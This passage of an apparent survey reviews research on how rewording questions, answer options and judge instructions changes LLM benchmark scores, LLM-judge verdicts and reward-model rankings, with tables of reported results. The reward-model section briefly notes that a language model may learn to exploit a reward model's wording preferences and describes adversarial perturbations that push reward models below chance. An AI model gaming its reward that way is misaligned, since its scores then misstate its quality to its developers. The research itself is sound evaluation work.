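The 63% covers all 15 kinds of change, including typos, quotation marks and blank lines, and it counts any change in the order, however small. For paraphrases alone, the average rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89, or between 0.92 and 0.93 when the prompt included solved examples. With six models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.89. Adding blank lines before and after the prompt disrupted the order most, lowering the correlation to 0.63.

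Lunardi and colleagues' ranking was easier to preserve because their models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording is unlikely to reverse the order of two models that are 20 points apart. Even so, 34 models form 561 pairs, and at a τ of 0.9, 28 of those pairs would change order. By the standard behind the 63%, such a ranking would count as altered. A benchmark with a single wording can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but a lead of one or two points may depend on how the questions were worded.

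### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

Qwen 3 comes in several sizes and can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning, so Faghih and colleagues used it to compare the effects of size and reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions with a changed verdict, first for answers without reasoning and then for answers with it.

| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
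|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 9.1 → 28.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 21.8 → 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 16.3 → 20.2 |
| 14 billion | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 16.3 → 19.2 |
| 32 billion | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 15.0 → 20.5 |

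On the first three tests, larger models were generally more stable, and reasoning made models of every size more stable. Higher accuracy explains part of this, because a model that gets nearly every problem right can rarely switch between right and wrong answers. With reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model answered all the original MATH-500 problems correctly.

On SimpleQA, reasoning made the verdicts less stable at four of the six sizes. The smallest model shows one reason. Without reasoning, it declined to answer 90% of the original questions, so its verdict was nearly always "not attempted". With reasoning, it declined only 38%, and almost all its additional answers were wrong. Reasoning can help a model work out a solution, but it cannot supply an obscure fact the model never learned. The comparison is rough because the two modes were not scored on exactly the same questions. For example,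 the largest model's SimpleQA results cover 1,024 questions without reasoning and 840 with it.

Lunardi and colleagues had models write out five lines of reasoning for each question and take a majority vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. Most of those models came out before developers began training models specifically to reason.

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without reasoning on questions with typos, missing small words and extra spaces, but not on paraphrases. These changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. Reasoning raised its scores on both clean and noisy questions but did little to narrow the gap between them.

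### Asking the model to paraphrase first

Models often answer a question correctly in one wording and not in another, so Faghih and colleagues tried to make use of the better wordings. In their method, self-paraphrasing, a model is told to write several paraphrases of a question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give a single answer. They tested it on part of SimpleQA. The table shows results before and after self-paraphrasing, and the last column leaves out questions that the model declined to answer.

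| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
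| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues interpret as partly recovering knowledge that the models had but did not reliably use. But all six also gave more wrong answers, and most gave far more. Out of every 100 questions, Qwen 3 8B attempted about 29 more than before and got only one or two of them right.

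Most of the improvement may therefore come from the models guessing more often. Telling them to answer every question, without any paraphrasing, might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this. GPT-4.1 is the best case for the method, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by only 0.2. Unlike the others, GPT-4o attempted fewer questions, and a larger share of its attempts were correct.

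### Medical questions

Wording can matter much more when someone asks about a patient's symptoms than in a quiz. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to reword 200 exam-style questions about medical cases. Half came from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and half from DiagnosisQA. The model made ten kinds of change, such as expanding abbreviations, reordering clauses and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones.

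Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed a check that required at least two of three entailment models to classify the rewording and the original question as entailing each other. A clinician then reviewed these and rejected 15, leaving 1,761, or about nine per question. The answer options stayed the same.

The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some trained on medical text. Depending on the model and the test, a rewording changed the chosen answer 7–17% of the time. On 15–37% of the questions, the model was right with at least one wording and wrong with another.

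A low share of unstable questions isn't always good, because a question that a model gets wrong in every wording counts as stable. The lowest share was for Qwen2.5 1.5B on MedQA, where the model answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. A medical version of Qwen 3 had the highest accuracy on MedQA, at 72%, but also the most unstable questions, at 37%. On DiagnosisQA, the same model had the fewest unstable questions, at 18%.

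Rewording the question itself was among the changes that most often altered the models' answers, and so was replacing clinical language with everyday language, especially on MedQA. Abbreviations and switches between active and passive sentences had less effect. The sensitivity to everyday language is a concern because patients are likely to write that way, although no patients wrote these questions.

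Medical training did not make models reliably more or less stable. Alkaeed and colleagues also measured each model's confidence, defined as the probability of the chosen option relative to the other four. Mistral 7B averaged 91% confidence on MedQA but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. Across models, how much confidence shifted was only weakly related to how often the answers changed.

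Some of the instability came from compression. To save memory, the researchers stored each model's parameters with less precision. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B without compression, the share of unstable DiagnosisQA questions fell from 20% to 12%. The effect varied, and on MedQA compression made one model look more stable. People who run small models on their own computers often compress them too, so they may see more instability than the developer's tests suggest.

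### Do people do any better?

None of these studies tested people on the reworded questions, so they do not show whether a person would have been more consistent. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made this comparison between people and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using 18 short stories.

Each problem consists of one story and two others, and the task is to choose the better analogy. In one example, a mule called Julius suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In the correct match, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but she can't afford them. The wrong match has similar events with different causes. Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring.

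Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct story often followed the first story sentence by sentence, while the wrong story did not. A reader could therefore find the right answer by comparing the sentences and ignoring the causes. They rewrote each correct story by hand to remove this cue and left the other two stories unchanged.

| | Original stories | Correct story reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% (31 of 36) | 72% (26 of 36) |
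| People | 78% (564 of 720) | 70% (503 of 720) |

People's scores also fell on the reworded stories, by 8.5 points, which suggests that the parallel sentences had helped them too. GPT-4's score fell further, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. GPT-4 gave five fewer correct answers, and an 8.5-point drop would have meant three fewer. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to show whether the difference is significant. Even after the drop, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people.

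GPT-4 differed from people more clearly in how it responded to the order of the two candidate stories. With the original stories, GPT-4 was right all 18 times when the correct story came first, but only 13 of 18 times when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

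## How much of the sensitivity comes from the way answers are graded?

In tests by Lunardi and colleagues and by Romanou and colleagues, rewording the questions lowered most models' scores by only a few points on average. Other studies report much larger swings. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite one in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 points. Hua and colleagues argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the grading. A model might answer "50 years" to one version of a prompt and "Fifty years" to another, and a rigid grader may give full credit to only one.

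### Grading by probability and grading by meaning

Hua and colleagues used six benchmarks to test four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models from OpenAI and Google. GPT-4o reworded the instructions to make 12 templates for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and 12 for each of the other three. Eight of the multiple-choice templates label the options with letters and four with numbers. Some require an answer in a set form, such as "I have chosen option B", and others just end with "Response:".

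Researchers often grade multiple-choice tests by log-likelihood scoring. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. This method may go wrong if the template tells the model to begin its answer with "I have chosen option", because an option without those words is then an unlikely continuation, whether it is right or wrong.

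With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Each question has four options, so accuracy with the worst template was no better than guessing. Hua and colleagues then had Gemma 2 write its answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether they matched the answer key. Average accuracy was 90%, and the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

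The table shows how similar the model rankings were from one template to another, measured by average rank correlation. The multiple-choice results (the first three rows) cover only the four open models. The last column comes from a separate check, in which three students graded one model's written answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same human verdict for all 12 templates |
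|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The LLM judge made no difference on MATH, where the usual grading program already simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal. Well-designed grading rules can therefore be as stable as an LLM judge. The judge also helped with an older model, Llama 2 7B from 2023, reducing the standard deviation on reworded prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8.

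With all seven models, the judge's rank correlation on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, is 0.90 instead of 0.50. But as with Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models, a wider range of ability makes the ranking easier to preserve. On ARC-Challenge, for example, all three commercial models scored higher than the four open ones.

The multiple-choice experiments also changed two things at once, by having the models write their answers and having a judge grade them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that switching between log-likelihood scoring and written answers can by itself change scores a great deal. On one test, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by log-likelihood and 45.7% with written answers, while Qwen3.6 went from 59.2% to 85.9%. Each method put a different model ahead by more than 25 points.

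NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, allows a cleaner comparison of the two grading methods because the models wrote their answers under both. The usual grading program counts shared words, so it would give "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference answer was "50 years". Using the judge instead raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87.

### The changes that remain

When students graded the answers, 73% of the questions had the same verdict with all 12 templates. The other 27% were mixed, meaning the model was right with at least one template and wrong with another. On GPQA, 48% of the questions were mixed. This is a strict standard, since one differing verdict out of 12 makes a question mixed, and the figure for each benchmark comes from only 50 questions and one model. Still, rigid grading can't explain these changes, because people judged the answers.

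Hua and colleagues emphasise the steady averages and conclude that models are more robust than earlier work suggested. That is true of the averages, but results on individual questions were less steady. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only half a point, while its answers to 14% of the sampled questions switched between correct and incorrect, so gains and losses must have largely cancelled out.

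Wording may not explain all of the remaining changes either, because several of the 12 MATH templates use the same wording and differ only in their solved examples.

The study also left the questions unchanged. A model can ignore the difference between "Select the correct answer based on your understanding" and "Review the available options" because neither contains information about the problem. A reworded question is a harder test because the model has to interpret the question again. The results therefore don't show that grading caused the changes that Faghih and colleagues found when they reworded questions.

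### The wording of the answer options

Log-likelihood scoring also depends on the wording of the answer options. A model may know a fact but give a low probability to an unusual way of expressing it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training models from scratch on the same content in different wordings.

They trained English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a collection of web text, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a machine translation of it. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter English model on text machine-translated into Spanish and back. If two models have learned the same facts, a fair test should give them about the same score.

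The usual method chooses the option i with the highest value of

log P(aᵢ | q)

where q is the question and aᵢ is the text of the option. Janeiro and colleagues' method, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of every option, written by Claude, and gives each option the score of its most probable wording:

sᵢ = max over j of log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

Here aᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the original wording and the other aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ are paraphrases. On a question about relationships between species, a small English model assigned a log-likelihood of −4.2 to the right answer, "parasite-host", and −3.6 to a wrong answer, "mutualism". It assigned −0.5 to "parasitism", a paraphrase of the right answer, so ParaEval counted the question as correct.

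The table gives the accuracy of each pair of models, with the gap between them in brackets.

| Test | Models compared | Usual scoring | ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | English and Spanish, 1 billion | 72.3%, 70.0% (2.3) | 70.5%, 70.2% (0.3) |
| MMLU | English and Spanish, 1 billion | 33.5%, 30.9% (2.7) | 34.4%, 33.9% (0.5) |
| MMLU | English and Spanish, 8 billion | 41.2%, 37.8% (3.4) | 42.1%, 41.7% (0.4) |
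| HellaSwag | English and Spanish, 8 billion | 54.6%, 53.0% (1.6) | 51.6%, 51.1% (0.5) |
| ARC-Easy | Original and back-translated English, 1 billion | 72.3%, 70.0% (2.3) | 70.4%, 70.3% (0.1) |
| HellaSwag | Original and back-translated English, 1 billion | 44.5%, 40.1% (4.4) | 41.5%, 42.7% (−1.2) |

The comparison between the two English models is the most informative, because it doesn't involve a second language. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, the model trained on ordinary text led by 4.4 points under the usual scoring but was slightly behind with ParaEval.

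This argument assumes that the models had learned the same things. Translation can lose or distort content, although LLM judges rated a sample of the Spanish training text 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the test is better, since a test on which every model had to guess would show no gap. On HellaSwag, ParaEval lowered the scores of both 8-billion-parameter models. On MMLU it raised both slightly, so it did not close the gap there by making the test less informative.

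The result also depends on how the options are scored. When Janeiro and colleagues divided each option's log-likelihood by its length, a common correction, ParaEval reduced the English–Spanish gap on ARC-Easy only from 4.3 to 2.5 points. When they averaged over the wordings of each option instead of taking the maximum, the gap was 4.8 points. They chose the maximum to test whether a model recognises a fact in at least one wording. As with "any accuracy", a good result doesn't mean that the model will recognise the fact in the wording a user chooses.

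ParaEval reduces the gap between English and Spanish scores by a smaller proportion for larger models. On ARC-Challenge, the gap fell from 4.4 to 3.1 points for Qwen2.5 72B and from 7.3 to 6.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. These models were not trained on matching English and Spanish texts, so part of the remaining gap may be a real difference in knowledge.

### Why every option needs paraphrases

Adding paraphrases can raise an option's score but never lower it, because the original wording stays in the comparison. If only the right answer gets paraphrases, it has more chances than the other options to get the highest score.

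Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and gives every wording of each answer a random score. With four options and one wording each, the right answer gets the highest score 25% of the time. If the right answer has six wordings and each wrong answer has one, six of the nine wordings are right, so the chance rises to 6/9 = 67%. If all four options have six wordings, the chance is 6/24 = 25% again.

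The smallest English model behaved much like this on MMLU. It scored 33% with the original options, 34% when every option had paraphrases, and 62.5% when only the right answer did. Llama 3.1 70B scored 53%, 54% and 66%. Janeiro and colleagues interpret a similar rise on ARC-Easy, from 72% to 80%, as a sign that many of the model's errors came from unfamiliar wording. The MMLU results show that extra attempts alone could produce much of a rise like that.

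Giving each option the same number of paraphrases doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because some options gain more from rewording than others. In one question, the right answer, "the direction of the motion", scored −7.2. A wrong option, "the amount of distance traveled during motion", scored −20.8, but its paraphrase "distance traveled" scored −4.4, higher than the right answer. The model had apparently been right because the wrong option was clumsily worded. On ARC-Easy, ParaEval changed 102 of the small English model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

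A paraphrase can also change what a question tests. One question asked how to identify a mineral. The correct answer, dragging an edge of it across a tile, scored −28.9, while the paraphrase "Streak test" scored −10.6 and won. A model might associate minerals with streak tests without knowing what the test involves. Fluent speakers on the research team checked 20 paraphrases in each language and rejected only one, but the sample was small.

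### Judges and their instructions

An LLM judge can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar words, but it is also a language model, so it may be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions. Hua and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with the students (a kappa of 0.92) and that replacing it with GPT-4o mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. They did not test whether rewording the judge's instructions would change its verdicts.

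Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items from collections that people had already labelled. Each judge graded every item under two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The table shows how much less often a judge gave the same verdict under two wordings than in two identical runs. It leaves out judges whose verdicts varied too much between identical runs.

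| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

Much of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most rating changes were also small. Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings for 85% of summaries, but its kappa was 0.94 when close ratings counted as partial agreement.

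Models from the same company share training data and methods, so their results are not independent evidence. After the researchers accounted for this, only the losses on coherence and truth were reliably above 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice. Larger models were not consistently steadier. Among three Qwen 3 judges, for example, the one with 14 billion parameters lost the least agreement on relevance, and the one with 32 billion lost the most.

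The software used to run a judge can also affect the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating in 99.8% of identical runs when the researchers called it directly, but in only 68.4% when they ran it through an agent program that handled 50 items at a time. Its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The effect of rewording, calculated as the difference between these two rates, therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge had become less reliable.

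The study depends on the instructions being true paraphrases, but in an earlier version not all of them were. One template had the judge say whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other templates, and a judge that answered correctly on both kinds appeared inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the test. A program now checks that paired instructions call for the same kind of answer, but no person has rated whether the instructions in each of the forty pairs call for the same judgment.

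These tasks are also harder than the one Hua and colleagues gave their judge, which only had to compare an answer with the answer key. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. Some of its judges rated answers against a reference answer, though on a scale from 1 to 5. Others rated conversations, summaries or open-ended responses. The researchers took published judging prompts, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and ran all five versions on five models across 33 combinations of task and dataset, for a total of 825 conditions.

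They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of ratings. Running an unchanged prompt five times on 100 samples per model gave a kappa of 0.89. For reworded prompts, the paper reports an average of 0.24 in the text but 0.40 in a table of results by task and model. Either would be a large drop. Judges given a reference answer averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. A reference answer therefore did not make judging stable by itself, but some models were stable when they had one.

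Ten people who rated 650 items using the same reworded instructions reached an agreement score of 0.80. Kappa can be negative, but Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If they did not rescale the models' figures in the same way, the comparison overstates how consistent people were.

Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge grade four models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the wording, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to fourth. Rankings from different wordings agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.18. On one set of everyday conversations, the ranking stayed the same under all five wordings. Each task had only 100 samples, so a few changed verdicts could reorder models with similar scores.

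### Pooling several wordings

If no single wording of a judge's prompt is clearly right, researchers can use several and combine the verdicts. Subasic and colleagues compared five wordings and found none that was always best. On three datasets with human ratings, the original prompt ranked third or fourth in correlation with those ratings, but the best prompt's correlation was at most 0.02 higher. Combining the five prompts made a larger difference.

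| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five | Verdict that more than half share | Shared verdict, or else the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The shared verdict has the highest correlations, but it exists only for items where one rating gets more than half the votes. On rating scales, 41% of cases had no such majority, and those are probably the hardest to judge. The averages cover every item, so the 0.05 to 0.12 by which they raise the correlation is a fairer measure of the benefit of pooling.

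Some of that gain may come simply from asking five times. Subasic and colleagues did not compare their method with five answers to one prompt at a higher randomness setting, which would take the same amount of compute.

To save computing, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the judge's first verdict would match the shared one, so that the judge could stop there. They estimate that this reduces the average from five calls per item to about two. But the estimate assumes that the first verdict always matches, and on rating scales it does so for only 44% of items. Combining that share with the classifier's reported error rates gives an average of about three calls. On yes-or-no tasks the first verdict matched in 94.7% of cases, so the researchers recommend using a single prompt there.

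That advice could be sound despite the low kappas on their yes-or-no tasks, which averaged between 0.26 and 0.39. Kappa discounts chance agreement, so it can be low even when agreement is high, if most of the verdicts are the same. A single prompt could then be adequate for measuring an overall rate but unreliable for picking out the few exceptions.

### Reward models

Developers often use a reward model to grade answers during training. It scores each response to a prompt, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. If the reward model favours certain wordings, it can distort test results, and the language model may also learn to exploit the preference.

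In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of responses, one better than the other. They altered the pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, and counted how often the model still gave the better one a higher score. The changes included paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Another change put a copy of the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it.

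All ten models became less accurate, and some of the more adversarial changes pushed their accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Seven of the models output a score directly, and the one that had been most accurate among them lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

One failure came from a surface cue in the original benchmark. In its mathematics problems, the better response always put the final answer in a box, and the worse one always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, so some of the original score had evidently come from recognising the format.

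Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each response y to a prompt x, and the training minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here r is the model's score, s is the human score, and α, set to 10, controls the weight of the second part. Suppose people gave a response 4 points, and the model gives it 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.3. The first part is 0.2² = 0.04, and the second is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so the training mostly pulls the two scores together. The first part is still necessary because a model could make the second part zero by giving every response the same score.

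For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases added as ordinary examples, each with the human score of its original. The table shows accuracy before and after the 28 kinds of change.

| Prompts | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Scores tied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
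| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Tying the scores together produced the smallest drop in accuracy in every row, but partly because accuracy on the original pairs was lower. On difficult chat prompts, the drop shrank from about 16 points to about 9. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from higher accuracy on the altered pairs. On safety prompts, the model was less accurate than the standard one on both the original and altered pairs.

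The benefit extended to changes that were not in the model's training data, such as typos and altered program code. It was less consistent on paraphrases, where the drop shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points for chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 for safety, but hardly changed for difficult chat (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly for reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). Later work, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), uses reWordBench to test new ways of training reward models.

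Wu and colleagues also tested whether the steadier reward model led to better responses. In one test, a language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. In another, the language model was also trained on responses picked this way. The steadier reward model's results beat the standard one's in up to 59% of comparisons, and controlling for response length did not change the overall result. But the judge in these comparisons was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, so some of the advantage may come from the judge and the reward model favoring similar wording.

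## Does training on paraphrases make models more robust?

Developers can train a model to treat paraphrases alike by adding reworded copies of its training examples, each with the original's answer, or by adding a consistency loss, which penalizes the model for responding differently to two wordings of the same input. Both methods usually make a model's answers more consistent across paraphrases, but the gains tend to shrink with stronger models and more data. A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and it can start giving the same answer even when a small edit changes the meaning.

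### How the two methods work

Suppose x is a film review, x̂ is a paraphrase of it and y is the correct label. Ordinary training minimises −log p(y | x), which shrinks as the model gives y a higher probability. Training on paraphrases as well also minimises −log p(y | x̂).

A consistency loss compares the model's probabilities for the two wordings. *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation* (2020) uses a common form of it to train a summariser. For a classifier, it is

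loss = −log p(y | x) + λ Σₖ p(k | x) log( p(k | x) / p(k | x̂) )

The sum runs over every possible label k and is zero when the model gives both wordings the same probabilities. λ sets the sum's weight. Training treats p(k | x) in the sum as fixed, so the sum pulls the paraphrase's probabilities towards the original's, but not the reverse.

Suppose the review is positive, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the paraphrase. In natural logarithms, the first part of the loss is 0.105 and the sum is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. With λ = 1, the total is 0.33. A reworded copy would instead add −log 0.6 = 0.51, but training with either method raises the paraphrase's probability of 0.6.

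The methods have opposite effects on the paraphrase when the model is wrong about the original. Suppose the correct label is "positive", and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 for the original and 0.6 for the paraphrase. Training on a reworded copy raises the 0.6, but the consistency term lowers it towards 0.1. The first part of the loss counteracts this by correcting the prediction for the original. That correction isn't available for unlabelled text, although the main attraction of a consistency loss is that it can use such text.

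### Small datasets and large ones

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Data Augmentation for Dialogue Language Understanding*, used reworded copies of flight requests to train a program that finds details in them, such as the departure city. They replaced these details with category names and grouped requests that contained the same categories. A sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one sentence and writes another, then learned to turn each request into others from its group. To get varied output, they trained the network only on the half of the pairs that differed most. They then automatically replaced the categories in the new sentences with cities and other details from the training data.

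With 129 original requests, the added sentences raised the F1 score from 67.3 to 73.7. With 515 requests it rose from 85.9 to 88.7, and with all 4,478 it fell from 94.9 to 94.8. Much of the gain came from new details rather than rewording. With 515 requests, Hou and colleagues got about 2.0 of the 2.9 points by keeping the original sentence patterns and only filling in new details.

Their network also learned from pairs that were not paraphrases. One request for all flights between two cities, with prices, was paired with a request for the types of aircraft that fly between them. This did not harm the labels, which only mark where the cities appear in the request, but a program that had to work out what the customer wanted would have learned something false from the same pair.

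*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) applied a consistency loss to unlabelled reviews, which were reworded by translating them into French and back. It compared error rates before and after adding this loss, for models that started with different amounts of general training.

| Starting model | IMDB film reviews, 20 labels | Yelp star ratings, 2,500 labels |
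|---|---|---|
| No general training | 43.3% → 25.2% | 50.8% → 41.4% |
| BERT, smaller version | 18.4% → 5.5% | 41.0% → 33.8% |
| BERT, larger version | 11.7% → 4.8% | 38.9% → 33.5% |
| Larger BERT, trained further on unlabelled reviews | 6.5% → 4.2% | 32.4% → 32.1% |

On Yelp, the gain shrank from more than nine points to 0.3. The last row suggests that much of the benefit came from exposure to unlabelled reviews, which BERT could also get by training to fill in missing words in them. The gain was also smaller when labels were plentiful. With 650,000 labelled Yelp reviews, adding back-translated copies lowered the error of the model without general training only from 38.4% to 36.7%.

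The gains did not necessarily depend on preserving meaning, either. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that replacing words at random worked at least as well as back-translation on film, business and product reviews. A review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, so its label can still be correct after a few words are replaced. On a task with scientific text, the model scored 7.5 F1 points lower with back-translation than with ordinary training, probably because the translation models had not been trained on such text.

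Results for reworded copies are even less encouraging with pretrained models. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tried back-translation and simple word edits with BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on six datasets. Neither method gave consistent gains, even when training data was limited. A plausible reason is that the pretraining text already contained many ways of saying the same thing.

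### Reworded reading-comprehension questions

All of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary text. That score can stay the same even when a model becomes more robust to rewording, so Gan and Ng (2019) tested reworded questions directly in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers are all phrases from those paragraphs.

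For a mild test, Gan and Ng trained a network to rewrite a question using a suggested word or phrase, such as "inconsistent" for "incompatible". They kept only rewordings with an automatic similarity score above 0.95 and showed 3,000 of these to human raters. Raters accepted the meaning in 78% of their judgments. Gan and Ng used a rewording only if both of its raters accepted it, and at most one per original question, which left 1,062 questions.

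For a harder test, they rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appeared near a wrong answer in the paragraph. In one paragraph, Doctor Who episodes had "been televised since 1963" and filming for high-definition television started in 2009. Asked when the series began "being shown in HDTV", a model correctly answered 2009. When the question used "televised" instead, it answered 1963.

Gan and Ng then retrained three models with 25,000 machine-written paraphrases of training questions, using a separate set for each test. The scores are F1, which here measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

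| Model | Mild test: original → reworded → reworded, after retraining | Hard test: original → reworded → reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 → 87.6 → 88.6 | 89.3 → 63.2 → 73.9 |
| DrQA | 76.3 → 74.3 → 75.0 | 81.0 → 48.9 → 49.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 → 73.5 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 38.3 → 47.5 |

On the mild test, BERT and DrQA recovered about a third of the points they had lost, and BiDAF nearly three-quarters. Scores on ordinary questions fell by about half a point at most. No one had checked the added paraphrases, and their similarity threshold was lower than the test's, so many had probably changed the meaning. The models evidently improved even though some of the answers they were trained on were wrong.

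However, the same network wrote the mild test and its training paraphrases, so the models may partly have learned the network's style. That can't explain the gains on the hard test, which people wrote. But the training questions for that test, like the test itself, used words that appear near wrong answers, so they prepared the models for this particular difficulty. The numbers are also small, with BERT's exact answers rising from 32 to 39 of the 56 questions and DrQA's from 22 to 23.

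### RoParQ

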